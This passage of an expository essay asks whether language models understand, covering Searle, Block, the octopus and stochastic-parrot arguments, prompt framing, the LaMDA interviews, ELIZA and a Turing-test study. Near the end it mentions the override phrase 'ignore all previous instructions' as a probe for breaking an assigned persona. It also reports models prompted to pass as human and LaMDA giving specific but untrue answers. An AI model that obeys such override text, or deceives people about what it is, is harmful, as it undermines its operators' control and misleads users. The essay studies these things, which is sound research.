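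The **robot reply** is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols connect with the world. Searle first points out that this concedes symbol manipulation alone is not enough. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

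This answer fits current multimodal models closely, because they turn pictures and sound into tokens before processing them. So if the Chinese Room argument worked in the first place, it still works for systems that handle images and action. But the brain, too, receives only nerve impulses from the eye, and nothing in a single nerve cell identifies their source. To explain why people understand and the robot does not, Searle has to appeal to the brain's causal powers.

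In the **brain simulator reply**, Searle's critics imagine a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the machine running it doesn't understand Chinese, they argue, then neither does the speaker. Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes whose connections correspond to the synapses. A man looks up which valves to turn, and after enough turning the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the power of real neurons to produce mental states.

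Searle considers it an empirical question whether some other material has this power, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. The comparison is awkward for him because chemists can check for photosynthesis by measuring what it produces. If good answers do not count as evidence of understanding, it is unclear what anyone would measure to find out whether silicon can understand.

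One objection to Searle's Chinese Room argument is that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour. Searle's short answer is that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. Discussing a robot that behaves just like a human, he agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. We have no such explanation for apes and dogs, and we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as us. His argument therefore doesn't deny understanding to other people. In Searle's view, behaviour is evidence of understanding when we don't know how something works, but stops being evidence once we know that it runs on a program. We already know this about language models, so anyone who accepts his argument must reject behavioural tests as evidence that they understand.

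### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to suppose that it "believes" a bishop is under threat and "wants" to protect its queen, since tracing the electronics would take far longer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and applied it to people and animals as well as machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett went further and held that if the stance reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs in the only sense there is.

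On the modest reading, a judge may say that a tutoring program "thinks the pupil has forgotten about friction" whenever that helps to predict its next hint, but the remark is not evidence that the program understands. On Dennett's stronger reading it is evidence, and more testing provides more of it. The stance can accommodate images, action and other people, since we use it on other people all day. But it may be too generous, as an imaginary machine shows.

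### A machine with every conversation in a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that keeps up its side of any conversation by looking up each reply. He was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but his argument also applies to understanding.

Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one of them always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. Block thinks this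 machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it will reply sensibly to anything.

Block compares the machine with Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does well against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's results are real, but they aren't evidence of his own ability at chess. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it earlier. But Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, however clever its makers were.

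The argument in steps:

1. The machine could respond sensibly to anything that anyone might say to it.
2. It is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its responses matters as well.

Could anyone build it? Block uses rough figures, and calls one of them utterly arbitrary. There are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour of conversation takes perhaps 100 sentences, so the table needs

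$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

entries. The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ particles. Block also describes a more economical version, a branching tree with a single stored reply to each thing the user might say. If the user types 50 of the 100 sentences, this still comes to about $10^{750}$ branches.

Block's argument does not require that his machine could be built, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. But a judge of real systems will never meet such a machine. There are $10^{15}$ possible first remarks, so a table with a trillion entries would not cover even those. If a system of ordinary size replies sensibly to remarks that nobody could have foreseen, the judge therefore knows that it is doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

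That leaves open what it does instead. Block suggests that a small set of stored conversations, along with tricks like those of the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, might do as well as most people in a long test, since people ramble, misread and get bored. A system could also answer from memory on popular topics and try to work out the rest. It is most likely to have stored the famous puzzles, so a good answer to one of them is poor evidence of understanding.

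Some people in AI might amend the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that explode in this way. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also describes a machine that meets the new condition. It predicts what you would type by computing the paths of all the particles in your body, and it can go on for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block doesn't think this machine is intelligent either, but he offers that only as an opinion. His conclusion is much less obvious here than it was for the table, because this machine simulates everything that happens in your brain, and anyone convinced by the brain simulator reply will say that it thinks.

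Testing with new questions would expose any table small enough to build, but no question would expose the particle machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the table machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. If that is right, conversation alone could in principle reveal the defect. For example, the machine cannot comment on this morning's news, because its programmers finished their work before it happened. Block answers that the programmers could have it play a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, and that ignorance of the news is not stupidity.

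The definition still fails if it includes images and action. If a system's senses deliver pictures made of a finite number of dots, it could see only finitely many things in an hour, and the programmers could list responses to all of them. Block's argument excludes only one way of producing answers, looking them up in a list, so it gives no reason to doubt that other people are intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

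### Words that lead only to other words

Another group of arguments concerns what a system learns from. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's point as the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes his comparison to a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols the person cannot read. Symbols must eventually connect with something outside language, such as what people see and do, though not all of them need to do so directly. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition.

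Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models in 2020. Their argument comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives the words and never the other side of the relation.
3. So it cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

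Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets very good at predicting the replies. One day it cuts in and impersonates one of the people, which works for small talk.

Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult. She sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is. It sends a reply like those her friend used to write to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" This may well satisfy her, but in Bender and Koller's view only because she supplies all of the reply's meaning herself. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. Encouragement doesn't help her this time, and the octopus can't offer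 anything better.

The two episodes support different claims. The catapult shows that an answer can satisfy someone and still be empty, which is a good reason to distrust users' satisfaction. The bear suggests that the emptiness will eventually show, but this prediction has not held up well for language models. A current assistant will produce passable advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could answer that the model has more words and still no meaning. But then the bear adds nothing to the argument, which rests entirely on its first two steps.

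In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that put language together according to probability without reference to meaning. Freire and colleagues interpret the phrase as a warning against inferring understanding from fluency, because training does not give a model the grounded, social relation to meaning that people have. People often take the phrase to mean that the models have no abilities or learned structure, which Freire and colleagues consider a misreading.

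In her 2025 debate with Bubeck, Bender still argued, as in the catapult example, that users supply the sense in a chatbot's text. Searle had written much the same in 1980, that any intentionality (the property of being about something) computers appear to have is in the minds of those who program and use them. Freire and colleagues call the effect *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that the impression of a mind can be stronger than the evidence for one without always being false.

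Readers can supply much of the meaning they find in a horoscope or a word of comfort. But suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of addresses, and the program runs and sorts them. Bender could say that only people give the addresses a meaning, and that may be so, but people's charity did not make the program correct. A judge who worries about generous readers should therefore prefer answers that something other than a reader's impression can check.

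### Where else meaning could come from

Step 1 of the octopus argument ties meaning to something outside language. Freire and colleagues point out that the parrot argument works only on this kind of theory, and that there are others. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a conceptual role view, on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, if something is a dog, it is an animal and probably barks. Even for people, concepts such as justice, prime number and quark are not based directly on perception, and text contains many of the relations between them.

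An older experiment, by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in 2022, bears on how much of this a model can pick up. They described a grid world to GPT-3 in text, with a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model could then use direction words that were not in the examples. It still could after they rotated the whole world, which kept the relations between directions, but not after they scrambled which word went with which direction. So the model relied on how the directions relate to one another, as the conceptual role view would suggest. The dispute is over whether that amounts to knowing what "north" means.

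Freire and colleagues doubt that the view fits language models. They argue that the inferences it describes don't look much like what goes on in a model, and that these inferences involve representations of the world that existed before any language. But they also accept that models can develop representations that track parts of the world, which weakens the second objection somewhat.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that meaning depends on the outside world but deny that each speaker needs her own contact with it. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, or the Andromeda galaxy without having been there, because they belong to a community whose use of those names traces back to the man and the galaxy. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the connection, but it might not if training on the text doesn't make it part of the community.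 Referring to something also takes less than understanding it. Many people can use the word "quarks" to refer to quarks without being able to say anything true about them.

These replies matter when the argument is applied to other people. Someone blind from birth can learn from others that orange is closer to red than to blue. If every word needed its own link to perception, she could not mean anything by "orange". Bender and Koller don't have to accept that conclusion, because she has touched and heard the world that other people describe to her. But then a few links to the world can support many words, and it is hard to say how many links are needed.

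Images and action also matter here. The octopus had only a cable, whereas current models receive pictures and sound, and an agent that deletes a file can find that the file no longer opens. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes, with some reservations, that this weakens the octopus argument. Most of the feedback reaches the model as more input text, and it changes the weights only if developers use records of such work in later training. Nothing physical is at stake for the model either. The textbook reports no known test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words mean.

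### "It only predicts the next word"

A more popular objection is that language models lack understanding because they are trained to predict text. The ethicist David Leslie has written that they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how probably the strings occur together, and so lack the basic capacity for semantics. Keller and Eisenmann answer with a comparison to evolution. Its goals of survival and reproduction are simple, but in pursuing them animals came to defend territory and form social bonds, which nobody could have predicted from the goals alone. In the same way, a network trained to predict text may develop complicated ways of representing what the text is about.

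The reply rebuts a bad argument but doesn't show that models understand. Simple goals can produce sophisticated processing, but they can also produce crude behavior, such as a moth circling a lamp. Researchers have to test a given model and examine its internal processing to find out which happened.

Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating understanding as all or nothing. When a model fails a task that people manage, critics often conclude that it lacks the capacity altogether. That inference would be hasty if applied to people, who differ widely in such capacities. The objection works against arguments from failure but not against Searle, who accepts that understanding comes in degrees and has a separate reason for saying the computer has none.

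### Taking part in human practice

On another view, understanding belongs to those who share a way of life. Behrooz Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, which holds that understanding a text involves more than getting information out of it. Readers bring assumptions from their own time and tradition, and the text can change them. Razeghi reserves "understanding" for people who read in this way and can answer for their readings. On this view, a language model's output is a candidate reading, which guides action only when somebody adopts it.

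Suppose a lease requires the landlord to give "reasonable notice" before a visit, and a model suggests that this means 24 hours. A housing adviser who adopts this reading may have to explain why a day is enough for a tenant who works nights, and the tenant can complain about her if she is wrong. Nobody can hold the model accountable in this way, even if 24 hours is correct.

Razeghi wants to know how people should work with these systems, and says explicitly that whether models understand is not his central question. He decides in advance to use the word "understand" only for people, which would be circular as an argument that models don't understand, but he doesn't offer it as one. Freire and colleagues come closer to making an argument. They say that human thought develops through bodily contact with the world and through practices with shared norms, while models train on the written traces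 of those practices without taking part in the same way.

But how much taking part does understanding require? Historians understand Babylonian contracts, although nobody has drawn one up for some two thousand years and they learned the practice entirely from its traces. A defender of the requirement will reply that historians grew up among people who make promises and collect debts, so they brought something to the tablets that a model lacks. That seems right, but it means that understanding requires taking part in some human practice, not necessarily the one under study, and all other people meet that requirement.

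It is less clear whether a machine could ever pass. An agent that works with a team for months, keeps its commitments and accepts correction takes part in a shared activity. If passing requires the ability to keep track of commitments and give reasons for them, a judge can test for that ability, but if it requires a human upbringing, no machine could pass and testing is unnecessary.

### What is left for a test to do

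The arguments differ in how much they leave to a tester.

| If a judge accepts that... | Then good answers... | And a test should... |
|---|---|---|
| no program is enough for understanding (Searle) | show ability only, whatever the system can sense or do | make no claim about understanding |
| only people brought up in human practices understand | show ability only | make no claim about understanding |
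| a text-only system cannot learn meaning (Bender and Koller) | cannot count for a system that has had only text | start with systems that also see or act, and check words against things |
| stored answers are not understanding (Block's table) | count if nobody could have stored them | use new problems |
| echoing someone else's intelligence is not understanding (Block's Jones) | count if the answer did not come from the questioner | remove hints |
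| readers supply much of the sense they find | count if they hold up without a generous reader | fix the scoring beforehand and use outside checks |

If the first two rows are right, testing for understanding is pointless, and the same is true of the third row for a model trained only on text. Each of these rows depends on a view of what understanding is, which a judge can reject without getting any facts wrong. The last three rows are hard to reject on any view. They describe ways a good answer can mislead, and a tester can take steps against each.

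A judge who accepts Searle's argument can still test a homework assistant and report what it can do, which may be all the company selling it needs. But a judge who holds that no success could show that a model understands can't consistently use its mistakes to show that it doesn't. Someone who dismisses the assistant's right answers as symbol shuffling, but cites its wrong answer about the fly in the jar as proof that it understands nothing, is counting performance as evidence only when the model fails.

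## How instructions and assigned roles shape a model's answers

A wrong answer can come from the frame as well as from a lack of ability. Language models train on text by textbook authors, novelists, salespeople, quiz setters and people joking, and these writers would not all answer a question the same way. A model therefore predicts better if its probabilities depend on who seems to be writing. Instructions, an assigned role and earlier remarks all affect who that seems to be.

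### A sum over speakers

Suppose we sort the possible writers into kinds of speaker, and call each kind $s$. Then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{context}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{context}).$$

The context is the model's entire input, including the question. The probability of an answer depends on how likely each possible speaker is in that context and how likely that speaker is to give the answer.

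Take a context with only two possible speakers, and the question of when engineers moved the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. One speaker, the player, goes along with any question and replies "nonsense" to one like this only 2 percent of the time. The other, the checker, does so 90 percent of the time. In a plain quiz the player is far more probable, but an opening line that allows the reply "nonsense" makes the checker more probable. With invented numbers:

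| Context | Player | Checker | Probability of "nonsense" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quiz | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064 |
| Quiz with the extra line | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.812 |

The extra line raises the probability from 6 to 81 percent, although neither speaker has become any better at recognising nonsense.

The model's own answers then become part of the context, so a single random draw can affect how clever the model looks for the rest of the conversation. Suppose that in the plain quiz it makes up a date for the bridge's journey. A player would do this 98 percent of the time and a checker 10 percent, so the checker's probability falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The model now has only a 2.5 percent chance of replying "nonsense" to the next nonsensical question. If the software had happened to pick "nonsense" the first time, the checker's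 probability would have risen to 70 percent and the chance of a second "nonsense" to 64 percent.

The formula is an idealisation. It holds for any way of sorting speakers, so it is not evidence that the network contains a list of them. The network computes the probability of each token directly, and real frames blend speakers that nobody could count. The formula does, however, show a limit of framing. Asking for a prize-winning chemist's opinion makes speakers who write like chemists more probable, but the model still has to get the chemistry right, unless the user has included it in the prompt.

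### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Hofstadter, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked OpenAI's GPT-3. In shortened form:

| Question | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
| The world record for walking across the English Channel | 18 hours and 33 minutes |
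| When the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time | October 2016 |
| When Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time | 13 October 2017 |
| What fried eggs eat for breakfast | Toast and fruit |
| Why President Obama's friends are not prime in number | He is not a prime number |
| Pieces of sound in a cumulonimbus cloud | About 1,000 |
| Cumulus clouds in a mile-high vase | About 1,500 |
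| Parts a violin breaks into under a falling jelly bean | Four |
| Parts the Andromeda galaxy breaks into under a grain of salt | An infinite number |

Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He saw no concepts behind them, only a vast amount of absorbed text. He thought most people never notice the lack of concepts because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in that text.

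Other people then changed the instructions. The discussion under a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, centres on a prompt that asks GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that really happened. The neuroscientist Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, tried four versions:

1. He introduced the model as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. It gave the Channel record as 10 hours and 33 minutes and dated the bridge's second trip across Egypt to 1978.
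2. He added a line in which the bot promised to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. It now did so for both, and still placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona.
3. He extended the promise to questions with no clear answer and had the bot explain itself. It declined to count the angels on a pin because angels are not physical beings and do not take up space.
4. He had it consider counterfactual questions too. It answered that there would be nine planets if Pluto were one.

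Sejnowski concluded that GPT-3 "is not clueless when properly primed", and that Hofstadter's result may have reflected his naive priming more than the model itself. If a person had given the same answers, he added, we might think they were playing along with a game.

GPT-3 gave Hofstadter and Sejnowski different times for the Channel record and different years for the bridge, so it was evidently making the details up. That is equally consistent with GPT-3 playing along and with Hofstadter's view that it was babbling at random. The second prompt, which allowed GPT-3 to answer "Nonsense", separates the two views. GPT-3 gave that answer to the bridge question but not to the Olympics question, which it could not have done if nothing in it had distinguished them.

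A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argues that warning the model to expect nonsense makes it much easier to tell nonsensical questions from sensible ones. He roughly guesses that a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense without the warning and about a 1 in 3 chance with it. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, which is odds of 4 to 1, a system that starts from 1 in 3 needs evidence that is 8 times as likely for a nonsensical question as for a sensible one. A system that starts from 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely. The distance between the subjects of "Obama" and "prime number" might be enough to provide the factor of 8, but a system would need some grasp of what bridges and countries are to reach the factor of 40,000.

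This is a good objection, and several readers' experiments support it. One reader mixed nonsense questions with obscure but sensible ones, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked for the names of Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Another got the same reply to a long multiplication. The model seems to have sometimes used its label for nonsense on anything it could not answer. A third reader had the software generate twenty candidate answers each time and keep the most likely one. GPT-3 then mostly replied that no record existed, which was right for several of the questions, but it answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, where a plain "no" would do. GPT-3 made a similar mistake in Sejnowski's own transcript, where it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants vary in size.

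Another commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker once crossed the Channel on foot, through the tunnel, in about 11 hours, so "Nonsense" was not clearly the correct reply.

The two sides tested different systems, as the second section uses the term. One was GPT-3 in a plain quiz, and the other was GPT-3 with an instruction. Hofstadter was right about the first, and anyone who used it without a warning line could have been given an invented record. But his inference that there was nothing behind the answers does not hold once the instruction is added. Sejnowski's comparison is also limited, because it used only two nonsensical questions and one sensible one. A better test would mix many of each, include odd but sensible questions, and count how often the model wrongly rejects sensible questions as well as how often it catches nonsensical ones.

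### Three interviews and a mirror

Sejnowski was interested in the nonsense questions because he wanted to understand why three interviewers, including Hofstadter, had reached very different conclusions after talking to two roughly comparable models. The models were GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, told LaMDA a story about a kindergarten. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion with a quick glance at Ramesh, Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh seems grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Lucy might feel slighted. Asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had earlier tried to play with Lucy, it answered that Lucy was learning that Mateo may not always be a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas argued that people in a conversation have to model one another, so a system that learns to predict conversations has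 to learn to model people.

The third interviewer was Blake Lemoine, whose job at Google was to check LaMDA for prejudice, for example against particular religions. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest, and that one day its output included a claim that it had a soul.

Lemoine became famous for *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), a transcript he published with an unnamed collaborator. It begins with LaMDA introducing itself as a language model. A few exchanges later, Lemoine tells LaMDA he is assuming that it "would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient" and asks whether that is true. LaMDA replies, "Absolutely," and adds that it is a person. Lemoine later tells it that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person.

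Lemoine also asked sceptical questions, including whether he might be projecting, and pointed out that LaMDA had described being in a classroom, which could not have happened. LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise, and stayed in character. By then the context contained many lines in which it had spoken as a person, so on the two-speaker model such a question should change little. Readers also do not know the exact frame LaMDA received, because Lemoine joined several sessions together and edited some of his own prompts for readability, including the one about sentience.

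Sejnowski proposes that the models were mirroring their interviewers. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He calls the mirroring a *reverse Turing test* because the conversation measures the person instead. A clever interviewer with clever prompts makes the model look clever too. He says the model will also deepen a person's passionate views. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) quotes him as saying that when he talks to ChatGPT, another neuroscientist seems to be talking back.

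Sejnowski also suggests a test in which raters score the intelligence of the interviewer and of the model in each conversation. If he is right, the two scores should be highly correlated. A low correlation would count against his view, but a high one would support it only if no rater saw both halves of the same conversation, since a clever question can make a mediocre reply look clever. The test would also need many interviewers talking to the same model. Sejnowski's three conversations involved two models, and he chose the conversations because their conclusions diverged.

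Hofstadter looks like a counterexample to Sejnowski's idea that a model reflects the intelligence of the person questioning it, because he is very intelligent and got foolish answers. Sejnowski can reply that Hofstadter deliberately asked foolish questions. But then the model reflects the text in the prompt rather than the intelligence of whoever wrote it, which is a more modest claim and much easier to believe.

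Replies that contain something the interviewer could not have supplied also count against the idea that the model is a pure mirror. Sejnowski himself gives an example. He told GPT-3 it was a neuroscientist and asked it to summarise a technical abstract on synapses for a seven-year-old. The summary missed some subtleties, but he thought it much better than any he could have written for that age. The abstract supplied the information, but by his own account Sejnowski could not have supplied the skill at simplifying it. In terms of the sum over speakers, the interviewer strongly influences which speaker the model continues, but has much less influence on what that speaker can do.

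Another test is whether the model ever contradicts a leading question. A model that only mirrors the user should not, but one whose developer has trained or instructed it to answer in a particular way might well do so, as Claude 4's instruction on consciousness suggests.

### The squirrel interview

Janelle Shane replied to Lemoine on her blog, AI Weirdness, with *Interview with a squirrel*. She wrote a reporter's questions and an introduction describing an advanced AI that was secretly a squirrel, and GPT-3 generated the answers. Asked what being a squirrel was like, the character said it got to run, jump and play all day. Asked what it would say to doubters, it invited them to come and see for themselves. In other interviews, GPT-3 generated answers for a Tyrannosaurus rex, which gave doubters almost the same invitation, and for the Chicago River, which said it enjoyed the green dye on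 St Patrick's Day.

Shane admits that her questions were leading, and says that interviews with a supposedly conscious AI work the same way. The training text also contains plenty of fiction and speculation about how such an AI would talk, which the model can imitate.

GPT-3 would claim to be a squirrel under Shane's frame whether or not it was one, so the claim is no evidence that it is. Likewise, "I am a person" is no evidence of personhood when the frame makes that reply very likely in either case. The squirrel interview shows only that LaMDA's statements about itself could not settle whether it had experience. It also does not show that GPT-3 understood nothing, since GPT-3 knew that squirrels run about and eat a lot, and it kept up a joke over several questions.

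LaMDA's training explains some of its stranger remarks. Google trained it to give replies that were, among other things, sensible and specific. When asked what brings it joy, LaMDA produced an answer about time with friends and family, which was sensible and specific but cannot have been true. A comment under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* quotes Agüera y Arcas as calling such replies bullshit and saying that this is exactly what the developers had asked for.

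### A psychiatrist who need not know anything

ELIZA, the program Weizenbaum (1966) described, worked much more simply. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", one rule finds "you" and "me" and puts the words between them into "What makes you think I … you", so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works just as well for "admire" or "owe", and nothing in the program represents what any of these words means.

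The best-known script made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that a psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". He later gave the example of a psychiatrist saying, "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco." The patient does not wonder why such a clever man knows nothing about fishing, because the psychiatrist obviously wants to hear the patient's answer. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), which quotes this remark, argues that Weizenbaum's later account is hard to reconcile with the title of his 1966 paper, so creating an illusion of understanding may not have been his original purpose.

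Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA performed best when users were first told to type as they would talk to a psychiatrist. This instruction lowered their expectations of a good reply without changing the program, and they supplied the missing meaning themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users still felt intimacy with ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

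Asking a chatbot to act as a therapist changes both its replies and the standard by which the user judges them. Ignorance can look like tact in that role, so a judge can learn little from it about how well the model understands. A role in which the user expects correct, checkable answers, such as a tax adviser or a mechanic, is much more informative.

### The same models with and without a persona

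In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) measured how much a persona helps a model pass as human. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

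The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. Both prompts gave the model the rules, recent news and other facts that a human participant would know, and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. One of them, the persona prompt, also described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old character who likes video games, uses some slang, usually writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

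| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| ELIZA | Fixed script | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators who could not tell the model from a human would choose the model about 50% of the time. With the persona, both groups chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they chose the real human. Without it, they chose the same model about half as often. Jones and Bergen had selected the persona by trying five prompts on seven models and keeping the best combination.

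Jones and Bergen see "a distinction without a difference" between crediting the models with passing and crediting the people who wrote the prompt. They argue that ELIZA's successes also belong to its programmers, and that a developer could train the persona into the weights so that no prompt was necessary. This seems right for the risk that most concerns them, machines that pass for people, because a victim of fraud does not care who thought of the teenage persona.

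To judge how much the model understood, we need to know what it contributed and what the prompt writers did. The prompt writers chose a character whom interrogators would find convincing. But they could not foresee each interrogator's questions, so the model had to work out what this character would say about a lunch spot or a bad exam. Jones and Bergen make a similar point in response to the charge that the model relied on simple tricks. They argue that it had to seem more human than an actual human in the same game.

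Seeming human did not require much knowledge. The prompt told the model to play a character who lacked "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend otherwise. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games and made small talk in 61 percent. When they chose a witness as the human because of something the witness did not know, they were right more often than when they chose for most other reasons. So part of the persona's advantage probably came from getting the model to show less of what it could do. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

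### Playing a role and believing

A prompt can make the same model answer as a teenager, a squirrel or a neuroscientist, so it is unclear whose beliefs the answers express. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks that a bare language model has no beliefs. When asked who first walked on the Moon, it produces the words most likely to come next, "Neil Armstrong". When asked where Frodo went after the destruction of the ring, it produces "the Shire" in the same way. To us the first answer is about history and the second is about a novel, but the model's basic operation does not distinguish between them.

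A chatbot gives a language model a dialogue prompt, such as a few lines that introduce a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI. The model then continues the AI's part, much as an actor would. When the character says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Shanahan thinks we may casually say it knows this, but only as we might say an encyclopedia does. He argues that to believe something in the full sense, a system must be able to check its words against the world, or at least against other people. He accepts that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as developers add cameras, tools or robot bodies. On this view, a false statement made in character is neither a lie nor a mistaken belief of the model's.

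One reply is that playing a part well requires knowledge. An actor can play a surgeon from a script, but she needs to know surgery if real surgeons may ask her anything they like. A surgeon, however, can easily play someone who knows no medicine. Success in a role is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. If a model solves unfamiliar problems in the role of a physicist, calling it role play does not explain the ability away. If it gets the same problems wrong in the role of a bored teenager, it may only be playing the part.

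This reply shows that a model has an ability but not that it believes anything, and Shanahan could accept all of it. If understanding is a kind of ability, that may be enough. The reply is weakest for roles that someone can fill just by sounding right. For example, ELIZA could pass as a therapist, and a model can describe grief by drawing on what people have written about it.

### How firmly the assistant persona holds

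A second reply to Shanahan is that assistant training makes one speaker much more probable than the rest, so the others contribute little to the sum over speakers. GPT-3 would play a squirrel or a river for anyone who asked, whereas a current assistant usually speaks as the same helpful character whatever the topic. If that character's claims are consistent across thousands of unrelated conversations, it becomes more reasonable to treat them as the system's own, at least on Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming it does.

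The nonsense questions illustrate the effect of this kind of training. According to a comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, ChatGPT handled all of them without special instructions when it was released in late 2022. Its developers had made something like the checker the default. Another commenter noted that such models still often made things up, so the default was not very reliable.

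Jones and Bergen's results give some idea of how firmly the assistant persona held in early 2025. When GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were told only to pass as human, undergraduates still picked out the real human nearly three times in four. When the prompt described a character in a couple of short paragraphs, the students found GPT-4.5 more convincing than their own classmates. The stability of the default persona therefore depends partly on how detailed the supervisor's instructions are.

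The assigned persona had weak points too. Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a known trick such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either. A judge can use the same methods to test whether a model will keep its persona, and should repeat them several times because the model may reply differently each time.

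## Removing the questioner's cues from the test

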